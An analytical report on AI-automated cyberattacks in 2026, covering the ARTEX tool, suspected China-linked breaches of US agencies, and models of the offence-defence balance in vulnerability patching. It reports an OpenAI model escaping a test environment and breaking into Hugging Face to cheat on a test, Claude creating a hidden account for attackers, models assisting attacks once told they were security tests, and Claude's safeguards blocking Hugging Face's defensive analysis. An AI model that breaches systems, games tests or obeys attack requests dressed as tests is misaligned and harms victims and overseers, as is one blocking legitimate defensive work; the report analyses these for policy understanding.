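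The FBI issued an alert on 13 November about ARTEX, a tool that automates cyberattacks. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) reports that some intrusions took under three hours from choosing a target to gaining privileged access. The operator sets a goal in plain language, and AI agents carry out most of the steps. ARTEX works with any model, but the FBI found that attackers mostly used DeepSeek's cheaper ones, which showed no visible resistance when the operator described an attack as a security test. The security firm Censys counted more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet. Amazon found Chinese-linked groups using the tool to steal access to AI models, which then supplied the computing for further thefts.

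On 4 December the *New York Times* reported that officials suspected China-linked hackers of using ARTEX against the CIA, the FBI and the Agriculture Department. Three accounts describe the newspaper's findings: Constantin's *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (2026), Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026) and AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026), which carries a Reuters story. The next day the FBI issued a public notice, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). The table separates public statements from what officials told the newspaper.

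| Who | How they stated it | What they stated |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Publicly | Chinese state-backed hackers used ARTEX against ConnectWise, an IT management company |
| Agriculture Department | Publicly | A cybersecurity incident affected its systems |
| FBI, 5 December | Publicly | Hackers using ARTEX and similar tools have targeted organisations worldwide since at least October, including government and law enforcement |
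| US officials | To the *New York Times* | They are quite confident that China-affiliated hackers broke into an unclassified system that the CIA and other spy agencies use to analyse open sources |
| Some officials and outside experts | To the *New York Times* | China-linked hackers probably also used ARTEX against the Agriculture Department and the FBI's National Crime Information Center, a police database |

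The FBI's notice does not identify the victims or the culprits (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). It uses the term "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" because of an executive order. The tools it describes are agents built on existing models, not superintelligence in the usual sense.

The accusation that China broke into the CIA and FBI systems comes from officials speaking to one newspaper. The White House, the FBI and the Chinese embassy did not immediately answer questions from Reuters, and CISA, the American cyber defence agency, declined to comment. Beijing routinely denies such charges. The use of ARTEX is poor evidence of Chinese involvement. The tool is Chinese and usually runs on Chinese models, but anyone could download it, and criminals have used it too. The officials' confidence must rest on something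 else, such as intelligence or the hackers' servers. SpyCloud, a Texas security firm, gave the newspaper research from a server that the hackers appeared to have rented.

Officials thought AI had probably let the hackers carry out several intrusions in quick succession. The officials did not know how significant the breaches were. What the hackers took remains unclear, according to *China-Linked Hackers Used AI to Breach CIA and FBI Systems, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026).

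### How the warnings compare with the attacks

Western agencies had warned of such attacks about two months before the engineer released ARTEX. On 22 June 2026 the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, published a joint call to action, *The AI shift in cyber risk*. The agencies warned that assumptions about cyber risk could go out of date "in months, not years", according to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026).

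The NCSC more specifically expects that by 2028 attackers will likely use AI to exploit known vulnerabilities in old technology at scale, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. British intelligence assessors use "likely" to mean a probability of 55 to 75 percent. The agency's head, Richard Horne, gave the forecast in June along with figures on the existing threat. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* reports that hostile states accounted for three-quarters of attacks on critical infrastructure over the previous year. In November the agency's head warned that Britain would likely face AI attacks on its infrastructure by 2028 and named China and Russia among the states increasingly using AI, according to AsiaOne's *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* (2026).

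Part of this forecast seems to have come true early. ARTEX mostly tries known flaws that the target has not fixed, and the FBI found that it works well against old services and neglected supplier websites. Its users were doing this in many countries by October 2026. Their method is the same as the one in the forecast, but they have not caused the widespread damage to infrastructure that the forecast might bring to mind.

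The NCSC also reviewed past attacks and said on 24 November that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to better ones. This made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the NCSC saw nothing new in the methods and thought that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks. Similarly, Meyers thinks ARTEX does what human hackers would do, only faster and against more targets.

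The November finding concerned real attackers, many of them using cheap models. A week later, the NCSC issued a more alarming statement in response to the Zero Energy tests, in which a frontier model worked without its usual safeguards. Hackers who gain access to such a model may soon do things that the November finding doesn't cover.

The NCSC judges in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is unlikely to change what hostile groups want but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. What a state gains from AI will therefore depend largely on how much achieving its existing aims is worth to it.

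### Secrets

All the campaigns above were partly or wholly espionage. Espionage suits current AI agents well because a spy agency can try thirty organisations and be content with getting into a few, and it rarely needs to enter a particular network on a particular day. *The End of the Gray Zone* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the 2015 theft of records from the US government's personnel office, which required a single success.

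Agents help less when the secret is on only one system, such as the instructions a rival has given to its trade negotiator. Hacking a well-known agency doesn't guarantee valuable secrets either. The system that the CIA used held unclassified material, some of which China could have found without hacking. Its users' searches might have been more useful, because they could show what American analysts wanted to know. The FBI's crime database might help a foreign service check whether police had recorded one of its people. Both uses are speculative because it isn't known what was stolen.

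Claude's sorting of stolen files in GTG-1002 may matter as much as the break-ins, because intelligence agencies can steal far more than their staff can read. But a model that invents logins may also misjudge documents, and those mistakes are harder to catch than a fake login, which an operator can test in seconds.

A state also gains little on its rivals from a tool that everyone has. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) reports Google's warning that AI extends the reach of weaker groups. If China used ARTEX against Washington, it used a tool that dozens of other governments could have downloaded. Its advantage, if it had one, was that it adopted the tool quickly. Dakota Cary, who studies Chinese hacking at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told the *New York Times* that China's security services are often among the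 first to use a better tool.

### Pre-positioning and disruption

An intruder preparing for a future crisis has to stay hidden for months or years. The FBI's Cyber Strategy of September 2026 lists this pre-positioning among the main activities of state hackers, and the Volt Typhoon group kept access to some American networks for years. Nobody has published a comparable case that depended on AI agents, though GTG-1002 came closest. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude created a hidden account that would let the hackers return. The group also apparently passed some of its access to others.

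Agents might instead reduce the need for hidden access. A state that could break into a network in three hours whenever it liked would not have to keep a secret way in, which the owner might find and close. But this would work only if the network were still vulnerable when the state needed to get in. In a crisis the owner may disconnect important systems or watch them more closely, so a careful state would probably still want access in advance.

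There is even less evidence of disruption in the AI cases. The campaigns described above stole information and left the victims' systems running. In August 2026 the NSA warned that unnamed hackers were using AI-written scripts against industrial equipment in ways that could have dangerous physical effects, according to Greig.

Earlier disruptive cyberattacks, carried out without AI, had mixed results. Bahrami and colleagues find that cyberattacks have helped on the battlefield only when the attacker was far stronger than its opponent, and even then in a supporting role. Russian cyberattacks accompanied the invasion of Georgia in 2008, and more recently Caracas briefly lost power as American forces entered Venezuela. Soldiers decided the outcome in both cases. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, it attacked communications and energy networks, but Ukraine soon recovered. Russian hackers later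 turned mainly to collecting intelligence for missile and drone attacks, which suggests that Russia found spying more useful than disruption.

### Money

Theft produces the clearest gain, because a state can spend stolen money without persuading a rival to do anything. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea, according to *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft...* (The Record, 2026). The sum is about three times what North Korean hackers probably stole in cryptocurrency in all of 2025, and roughly a fifth of South Korean estimates of the North's annual national income, although the thieves will lose some of the money in laundering.

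AI's part in the theft is disputed. Binance's own investigation, which the science and technology site Futurism reported in November 2026, described months of preparation that included sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. The security executive Ori Segal told *The Jerusalem Post* that the tool belonged to Binance and was the only new element in the attack (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, 2026). In his view, every other step could have happened without AI.

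If he is right, we can learn little from the theft about how AI improves North Korea's hackers. But it shows that AI can also affect relative power by creating new targets, because intruders can take over the AI agents that an organisation has given access to money or secrets. A state that adopts AI quickly could therefore become more vulnerable to one that hardly uses it.

### Speed, intensity and control

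Before hackers had capable AI agents, political scientists had explained why cyber operations often disappoint. In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), Lennart Maschmeyer argues that they depend on turning a system against its owner without the owner noticing. The attacker did not design the system, does not fully understand it and could lose access at any moment.

How useful an operation is depends on its speed, intensity and control. Speed is how quickly the attacker can prepare and carry it out, intensity is how much harm it does, and control is how far the attacker can determine what happens and avoid discovery. Maschmeyer, quoted by Bahrami and colleagues, argues that "a gain in one variable tends to produce losses across the other two".

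An attacker who hurries has less time to find the most important systems and learn how they work, so the attack does less harm or has unexpected effects. A more harmful attack usually has to reach more machines or better-protected ones, which takes longer and creates more chances for something to go wrong. An attacker who wants precise control has to study the target patiently and avoid doing anything conspicuous.

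Maschmeyer's evidence comes from Russian operations against Ukraine. Hackers spent about nineteen months preparing to cut the power in December 2015, and blacked out some 225,000 customers for only several hours. In 2017, attackers achieved greater intensity with malware called NotPetya but lost control of it. It caused billions of dollars of damage, far more than the power cuts, but also spread around the world and hit Russian companies.

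### Lindsay's reading of Stuxnet

Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, is the best-known example of computer code causing physical damage. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially confirmed this. The code entered Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and made centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, run at harmful speeds while showing operators normal readings. Iran had to replace about a thousand centrifuges. Estimates of the resulting delay to its nuclear programme range from almost nothing to about two years.

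In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), Jon Lindsay argues that cyber weapons like Stuxnet mostly favour powerful states, whereas many commentators took the attack as proof that such weapons would let weak states threaten strong ones. The attack required detailed intelligence about the plant, rare engineering skills and a great deal of preparation, all of which favoured powerful states. The attackers also had to restrain themselves, because destroying every centrifuge at once would have revealed the attack. They damaged the machines gradually and hoped that the Iranians would blame bad parts or poor workmanship.

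Lindsay also disputes the idea that anonymity makes cyberattacks impossible to deter. He thinks states choose them when deterrence is working, because they want to do some harm without starting a war. Sabotaging Natanz was attractive partly because bombing it would have been much more dangerous.

In Maschmeyer's terms, the attackers accepted slow preparation and limited intensity in exchange for control. If AI agents could have done the preparation in weeks, or allowed more damage without discovery, the United States and Israel would have gained more. Whether agents can do this depends on what made the preparation slow.

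### Whether agents loosen the trade-offs

Bahrami and colleagues think human labour has been the main constraint on cyber operations, because analysts can study only so many targets and hackers can run only so many operations. They expect automation to remove these limits, which have lasted thirty years. Two of the paper's authors, including one of the lead authors, work for Dreadnode, which builds offensive AI, and so have an interest in this conclusion.

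They also define speed and control differently from Maschmeyer. They define speed as being able to act soon after a decision, even if access was prepared years earlier, while Maschmeyer includes the preparation. They define control as being able to repeat an attack and having a credible threat. A weapon could meet both tests and still spread to the wrong country, so their argument is compatible with much of Maschmeyer's.

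There is fairly good evidence that the trade-off between speed and intensity is weaker for attackers who want to hit many targets. ARTEX lets small groups attack many organisations at once, and many modest effects can add up to a large one. Bahrami and colleagues suggest comparing how fast an attacker does damage with how fast the victim recovers. Suppose an attacker disables ten systems a day. The damage won't build up if repair crews can restore twelve a day, but if they can restore only eight, sixty systems will be down after a month. On this reasoning, AI agents could turn brief disruptions into lasting ones by doing damage faster than victims can repair it.

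However, an attacker has to keep finding systems to disable. ARTEX most easily breaches organisations whose systems have old flaws, and a government under daily attack would have strong reason to fix or disconnect those systems. Defenders could also use AI agents to speed up repairs.

Attackers still seem to give up some control when they move faster. Constantin reports that Joe Lin, who runs an American company that builds offensive cyber tools, said of ARTEX that "you're trading off on stealth, and you're trading off on depth". The FBI describes bursts of traffic that set off alarms, and some attacks carried the tool's name in the data they sent. Yet ARTEX moves so fast that defenders struggle to respond. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Artex and other AI hacking tools are giving government defenders less time*, reports that Amazon executives disagree with Lin and say attackers can move quickly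 and still blend in, even when their tools leave recognisable traces.

Both views may be right about different attackers, since a skilled team can use an agent for some tasks and do the delicate ones itself. The SilkParasite hackers seem to have worked this way. They stayed hidden for most of a year, and AI saved them some time writing code. Such a group faces a slightly weaker trade-off, but its pace still depends on people.

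Control also requires knowledge of the target, and newer models may help more with this. On the Zero Energy range, OpenAI's Astra models investigated unfamiliar systems on their own, which is the slow work that Maschmeyer thinks prevents an operation from being both fast and precise. But GPT-6 Astra was weak at avoiding detection, which suggests that agents may learn to understand a system faster before they learn to explore it unnoticed faster.

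Agents could make the trade-off between intensity and control worse. An agent that wrongly reports a working login wastes its operator's time, but if it wrongly reports that malware will stay inside one power company, the operator may start something like NotPetya. A government could reduce this risk by having people check each step, as GTG-1002 did, but it would lose some of the speed. It could also rehearse on a copy of the target. Agents can help build a copy of a company's software, but the makers of Stuxnet needed to know how real centrifuges behaved, and a language model can't work that out from a network scan.

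The trade-offs matter most to a state trying to coerce a rival. Thieves and spies can accept failed attempts and can usually wait. A government that threatens to turn off a port's cranes on Friday has to be fairly sure the cranes will stop on Friday and start again when the rival gives in. None of the AI-assisted campaigns made public by early December 2026 required that kind of timing.

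## Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Attackers and defenders can use the same AI models to search for the same vulnerabilities. An attacker can use a vulnerability the day they find it, but a defender has to get a fix onto every affected computer, and each one stays vulnerable until it is fixed. Who gains more from AI therefore depends as much on how fast organisations fix their software as on how well the models find vulnerabilities.

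### From discovery to an installed fix

The process starts when a person or an AI model finds a vulnerability in a program. Someone then has to triage it, which means reproducing the problem, confirming that it is real and judging how serious it is. The finder reports the flaw privately to the program's maintainers, who write and release a fix, called a patch. After an agreed time the details become public, usually with an entry in the CVE list, an international catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Everyone who uses the program still has to install the patch.

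AI has sped up the discovery of software flaws the most. Microsoft released more than 1,400 fixes in October 2026, about fourteen times its normal monthly number, and credited large language models with finding so many flaws (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*). A company that owns its code and employs the engineers can also speed up repair. Anthropic reported in May that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before, and that the latest release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had more than five times as many patches as usual.

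Installing patches is still slow. The owner of a system may have to test a patch, get approval and stop a machine that normally runs day and night. The credit-rating agency Moody's found that organisations took a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting and 107 days for other flaws (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*). Verizon, the American telecoms company, found that organisations had fully fixed only 26 percent of the known exploited flaws detected on their systems, and that repair times were rising (Sultan, 2026, *Only 26% of Detected CISA Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Fully Remediated*).

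Attackers move much sooner. The security company Rapid7 found that in the third quarter of 2026 they exploited high-severity flaws within three days on average (Townsend, 2026, *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*). It also found that 71 percent of exploitation began within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). Moody's used February 2026 data on flaws disclosed over the previous two years, so its figures and Rapid7's cover different flaws and dates, but that difference can't explain a gap between days and months.

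AI may be widening the gap by helping attackers learn from patches. An attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw that was fixed, then use it on computers that still have the old version. Security engineers call a flaw with a published fix an n-day. Google's researchers concluded that fast use of serious flaws, rather than a surge in zero-days, had driven the rise in exploitation in 2026. One of them suggested that hackers may find it easier to use AI to study patches than to search for zero-days (Greig, 2026, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation*).

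### Where Project Glasswing got stuck

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give security researchers access to its frontier models so they could find and repair flaws. It also uses its models to search for flaws in open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse and which is often maintained by volunteers. Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard (2026) shows the status of the findings as of 2 November.

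| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Human review is the main bottleneck at the start of the process. Six security firms reproduce the findings and write the reports, and they had reviewed about a sixth of the findings. Anthropic has tried to get around this by sending 3,225 of the 5,087 reports straight to maintainers without an independent check, which leaves the checking to the maintainers.

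In May, maintainers had patched 97 of the 1,596 flaws reported to them, or 6 percent, according to a dashboard entry that Openwall (2026) quotes. That share later rose to about 12 percent, but the number of reported flaws without a patch also rose, from about 1,500 to about 4,460.

VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, takes a harsher view. Its researcher Patrick Garrity found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 more than in September (VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026). He had already noted in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) that the dashboard and the ledger don't match. The dashboard counted 421 patches at the time, and it added about 200 more in the period when the ledger gained 15. The ledger hides a flaw's details until its disclosure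 window closes, which may account for part of the difference. On either count, maintainers have yet to patch most of what Anthropic has reported.

Some of the reports were also poor. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used data-transfer program, had received 45 reports by early November. He had examined 34 and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Garrity found in September that Claude had rated 91.5 percent of a set of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3 percent of them that highly. Anthropic reports that 94.2 percent of reviewed findings are real, but that figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix.

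An attacker with the same 37,966 findings would have much less to do. It could pick the few that affected its target, test whether they could be exploited and ignore the rest, without writing a report or persuading a volunteer to read it. Defenders can't be as selective, because they don't know which flaw an attacker will use.

### Why more searching can help attackers first

Researchers often express the offence-defence balance as a ratio. If a state has to spend $3 million on an attack to beat $1 million of defence, the balance is 3 to 1. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, object that this assumes the ratio stays the same when both sides spend more. In their example, a wall along half a border does little good because the attacker goes round it, but twice the spending closes the gap.

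Their model of zero-days has the same logic. Suppose a defender's software contains N flaws, and that the attacker searches hard enough to find A of them on average and the defender hard enough to find D. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed, which are a share (N − D)/N of the total. Until one side has found everything, the attacker can expect to hold this many zero-days:

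A × (N − D)/N

If AI lets both sides find the same share q of the flaws, then A and D both equal Nq and the formula becomes Nq(1 − q). The table shows the result for 100 flaws.

| Share each side finds (q) | Attacker finds | Defender also finds | Attacker keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 81 | 9 |

When both sides find few flaws, they mostly find different ones, so the defender misses nearly all of the flaws the attacker finds. The attacker's stock of flaws unknown to the defender is largest when each side finds half of all flaws. Beyond that point, the stock shrinks because the defender finds more of the same flaws.

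Nobody knows how many flaws remain in the world's software, so nobody can say where it is on this curve. Microsoft's figures suggest that defenders are far from finding them all, since each month's count should be falling if few were left. *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (Krebs, 2026) reports that the company fixed nearly 1,000 flaws in September, more than 1,400 in October and 1,093 in November.

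### When half the users are late

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model treats a flaw as closed once the defender has found it. Real users remain exposed until they install the patch. If only a share p of them install it in time, the average user is exposed to this many of the attacker's flaws:

Nq(1 − pq)

If q = 0.9 and p = 0.5, the attacker has 9 flaws that work against everyone because the defender never found them. It has another 81 that work only against the half of users who patch late, so the average user is exposed to about 40 of these. That brings the average user's exposure to about 50 flaws, compared with 9 if everyone installed patches on time.

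Late installation of patches can remove the defender's advantage altogether. If half of users install them late, the attacker has 18 usable flaws when each side finds a fifth of the 100 flaws and about 38 when each finds half, and the number keeps rising until both sides have found them all. It starts to fall before then only if more than half of users install patches on time. Even if 80 percent do, the attacker has 20 usable flaws when both sides find all 100, slightly more than the 17 it has when each finds a fifth.

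These calculations assume that the attacker has to find each flaw itself. If the attacker can also learn about flaws from published patches, a user who never updates is exposed to every flaw that either side has found, which at q = 0.9 is 99 of the 100.

The figures from Moody's and Rapid7 suggest that fewer than half of organisations patch in time to stop attackers who strike in the first week. If so, when both sides get better at finding vulnerabilities, attackers currently gain against the average organisation, and defenders gain only at organisations that install patches quickly.

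The model also assumes that the two sides discover flaws independently. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that correlated discoveries would favour the defender. If both sides used identical tools and found the same flaws, the attacker would have no zero-days. In Anthropic's ledger, 1,654 of the 7,349 entries are duplicates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as flaws that match another of Anthropic's own findings. Garrity instead treats them as a sign that other people found the flaws first. Under Anthropic's definition, the duplicates are some evidence that similar AI models find the same flaws fairly often. A defender who searches with the same AI model as the attacker would therefore probably do better than the formula predicts.

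The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search. But developers keep writing new code, so defenders gain in the long run only if they find flaws faster than developers create them. Garfinkel and Dafoe think that tools that can do this would decisively favour defence.

Finally, the formula gives the number of flaws the attacker has left, but an attacker may need only one. With 100 flaws and q = 0.9, the chance that the attacker is left with none is less than one in ten thousand. Each side would have to find about 99.3 percent of the flaws for that chance to reach 50 percent. A fall from 16 zero-days to 9 reduces the attacker's reserves and choice of targets, but may not keep it out.

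### The case for attackers

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments from earlier research that offence has the advantage in cyberspace and nine that defence does, then considers how AI might change each. The best known is that attackers need to succeed only once. Lohn concludes that the field is too varied for a single answer and calls his assessments preliminary. One difficulty is that "balance" can refer to cost, damage, political influence or inconvenience. Even cost is hard to estimate, since figures for offensive operations differ by a factor of a million.

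Another argument Lohn lists is that attackers choose when to strike. This choice is most valuable just after a patch comes out, when the flaw is public and most users have not updated. AI increases this advantage by shortening the time attackers need to turn a patch into a working attack.

Lohn also lists the claims that defence requires reliability and involves more bureaucracy. A hacker whose tool crashes can try another target, but a hospital can't install a patch that might stop its monitors, even if an AI wrote the patch in a minute. AI will do little to speed up a decision that waits for a weekly meeting.

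*Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the American think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), builds on this difference. It accepts that AI has so far helped defenders on balance, by letting them work on a larger scale and respond to attacks as they happen, but gives three reasons why frontier AI could change that.

One factor is reliability, because attackers who don't mind collateral damage lose less when an AI system fails and can deploy it before it is dependable. This fits the criminals who used ARTEX in attacks that set off alarms. It applies much less to a state that wants quiet, precise access, since an agent's mistake could expose an operation that took years to prepare.

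CNAS also worries that the cost of running the best models could favour attackers, because an attacker can spend its whole computing budget on one part of a network while a defender has to protect all of it. This argument looks weaker in 2026 than it did before. The median successful attack on the Zero Energy test network cost $168, and a company could pay that to test its own defences every week. Glasswing was held up by human review rather than computing, since Anthropic had far more findings than people could review. The argument would become stronger again if the most capable models needed much more computing, or if a defender had to search millions of lines of old code as thoroughly as an attacker searches one component.

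CNAS's remaining reason is that AI could automate an attack from beginning to end. Sophisticated operations used to take months of planning and thousands of hours of work, which made them hard to coordinate with an invasion. Lohn lists "attack takes time" among nine advantages of defence, and AI has weakened this one most. ARTEX's intrusions were fast, but they were not the precisely timed sabotage that CNAS has in mind.

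### The case for defenders

Lohn's list pairs the idea that attackers need only one success with the reply that they must get through all the defences. One flaw may let an intruder into a mail server but not into the system that runs the turbines. AI agents are getting better at moving from one to the other, so layered defences give less protection if an agent can get through every layer in a night.

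Layered security still gives defenders more chances to notice an intruder, and defenders can observe their own networks. In the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict*, Lennart Maschmeyer, who formulated the subversive trilemma, bases his case that AI favours defenders on this advantage. He argues that AI is better at the fast, accurate detection that defence requires than at the creativity and deception that offence requires, which it does badly. State hackers depend on deception more than ordinary criminals do, so he expects automation to help them least.

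His main example is an OpenAI model that escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on the test. It carried out 17,600 actions in four days, about three a minute. Hugging Face, which was using its own AI agents, detected it almost at once.

The model's noisy behaviour is weak evidence of how an agent would act if an intelligence service told it to be quiet, because the model was trying to cheat on a test and had no instructions to hide. It also got into the network before the company stopped it. GPT-6 Astra's weakness at avoiding detection supports Maschmeyer's view that AI is poor at deception, but the experiments that the Astra models devised on Zero Energy count against his view that AI lacks the creativity for offence.

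Defenders don't always have the best tools for detection either. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the intrusion with Claude, the model's safeguards blocked the work, and the company had to use Chinese open-weight models. Restrictions on who may use a model can therefore slow defenders as well as attackers.

Maschmeyer expects attackers to exploit organisations that are slow to adopt AI at first, and defenders to gain a lasting advantage once most have adopted it. One reason he gives is that detection models improve with more data, which large security companies can collect from thousands of clients.

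Another argument on Lohn's list is that defenders determine the terrain. They can disconnect a system, replace it or divide a network into separate zones, and an attacker has to deal with whatever they build. AI adds to this advantage because developers can use it to search new code for flaws before release, when no attacker can yet see the code. In the model, this means the defender searches first. But this helps only with new software, and many of the systems a state would most like to sabotage are old.

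Some experimental evidence suggests that defenders can keep up if they keep adapting. In *Agentic AI and the Cyber Arms Race*, Oesch, Hutchins and colleagues (2025) trained an attacking agent and a defending agent against each other in a simulated network. Each agent regained some of the performance it had lost when the researchers retrained it against the other's latest version. An organisation that never retrains its defensive system would not get this benefit.

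### What the 2026 figures show

By 13 November, VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs (publicly catalogued software flaws) for 2026 (Cornelißen 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). CVE.ICU, a site that tracks them, had 97,664 the next morning, about twice its total for all of 2025. If AI mostly helped attackers, the number of flaws they exploit should have risen at least as fast.

Several organisations count different sets of exploited flaws. KBY Technologies' *Patch Tuesday 2026* (2026) covers flaws in Microsoft products, and its *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) covers the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. Google's figures, which Greig reports, cover flaws that became public and were exploited within the same period.

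| Count | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CVEs recorded (CVE.ICU) | 48,150 | 97,664 by 14 November |
| Microsoft flaws | About 1,180 | 5,552 by 30 November |
| Microsoft flaws exploited | 23 | 21 by 30 November |
| Additions to the US list of exploited flaws | 224 | 324 by 27 November |
| Flaws disclosed and exploited (Google) | 127 | 141 by the end of August |

Microsoft's figures are the most encouraging for defenders. The number of flaws the company published rose 4.7 times while the number that attackers exploited hardly changed, as one would expect if AI were helping the company find flaws before attackers did. October's release fits this pattern, since attackers were already using only one of its more than 1,400 flaws.

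The other counts are less reassuring. Additions to the US list rose by 45 percent, and Google's figure would reach about 210 for the year if exploitation continued at the same rate, two-thirds more than in 2025. VulnCheck finds that attackers exploit a steady 1.4 percent or so of recorded flaws. Although the share is steady, twice as many recorded flaws means twice as many exploited ones. By VulnCheck's broader definition, that is roughly 1,400 in 2026, compared with about 670 in 2025.

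Flaws found by AI don't seem to be unusually useful to attackers. In July, VulnCheck reported that attackers had exploited about 1 percent of them, and one of its researchers concluded that AI was helping research more than exploitation (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). By November, attackers had exploited two of the 442 CVEs that VulnCheck attributes to Anthropic. One likely reason for the low rate is that models find many minor flaws that no attacker would bother with. Another is that these counts include only publicly reported flaws, so they leave out any that a government finds and keeps for its own use.

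None of these totals measures how much damage attackers did. A single flaw can let them into one network or ten thousand, and ARTEX's users attacked many organisations through old flaws. The totals also miss undetected intrusions, which a spy agency would value most. Rapid7 saw AI in only 8 percent of the incidents it tracked in the third quarter, but investigators often can't tell whether a person or a model issued a command.

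The evidence from 2026 favors neither side overall. Defenders have made large gains in finding flaws, and in repairing them where one well-staffed company controls the code. Attackers have gained most in the weeks between a patch's release and its installation. More patches may lengthen that period, since Krebs notes that security experts see Microsoft's huge releases as an extra strain on the teams that handle them.

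### Why the balance differs between countries

If the outcome depends mainly on repair, two states with equally good AI can fare very differently. For example, the invented countries of Estmark and Corvia both run the same software, which has 100 flaws. In Estmark, 90 percent of organisations install patches in time, compared with 30 percent in Corvia. The table uses the formula for late installation to show how many of an attacker's flaws work against an average organisation in each country.

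| | Each side finds 20 of the flaws | Each side finds 90 of the flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Estmark | 16 | 17 |
| Corvia | 19 | 66 |

When flaws were discovered slowly, Corvia's poor patching habits made little difference, because attackers knew of few flaws and patches fixed few of them. Once AI finds most of the flaws, Corvia is almost four times as exposed as Estmark, so Estmark gains power over it without having a better AI model or better hackers.

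The percentages are invented, and the figures from Moody's and Verizon describe organisations, so they can't be used to rank real countries. A national average would also be a poor guide to power. Estmark's ability to threaten Corvia's electricity supply depends on how quickly Corvia's grid operator repairs its systems. A country with well-secured banks may still run its water pumps on unsupported software. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) calls organisations that lag behind in this way "trailing-edge" and predicts that they will face far more attacks as AI replaces the skilled people whom most steps of an attack used to require.

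A country's dependence on computers also matters. A rich state may repair its systems faster than a poor one but still have more to lose, because its hospitals, ports and payments all rely on networks, while the poor state may have few systems that a rival could usefully attack. Oesch and colleagues think this difference could let smaller states use AI agents to disrupt larger ones, and that the agents could also leave organisations that can't afford good defences more exposed. A small state might therefore be able to do more harm abroad while becoming easier to attack at home.

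When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, it protects users in every country that installs the patch, including rivals of the United States. But every intelligence service can also learn from the patch where slower countries are vulnerable. The 1,400 fixes in October may therefore have reduced the risk to a ministry that installs patches promptly and increased it for one that updates its computers twice a year.

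A government that finds a zero-day faces a similar choice between keeping it secret and telling the software's maintainers. If it keeps the flaw secret, it can use it against a rival, but its own organisations remain exposed to anyone else who finds it. AI makes secrecy riskier, because another state with a similar model is more likely to find the same flaw. Secrecy makes most sense when the rival uses the software much more than the government's own country does. Telling the maintainers makes most sense for a state that patches quickly, because it can fix its own computers while many of its rival's are still vulnerable.

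Maschmeyer warns that American allies with weak cyber defences will become even more vulnerable, and that hackers could use those allies' networks to launch operations against the United States. He recommends giving these allies AI-based defences and sending American teams to look for intruders on their networks. The allies would have to trust Washington with access to their networks.

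## How AI changes intelligence analysis and warning

An intelligence service gains little from collecting more material until someone works out what it means and tells a person who can act on it. AI now helps with processing, analysis and delivery, the three steps that follow collection. There is good evidence that it speeds up processing. It is harder to tell whether it improves analysts' judgement, and it helps least when leaders ignore a warning.

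### Processing

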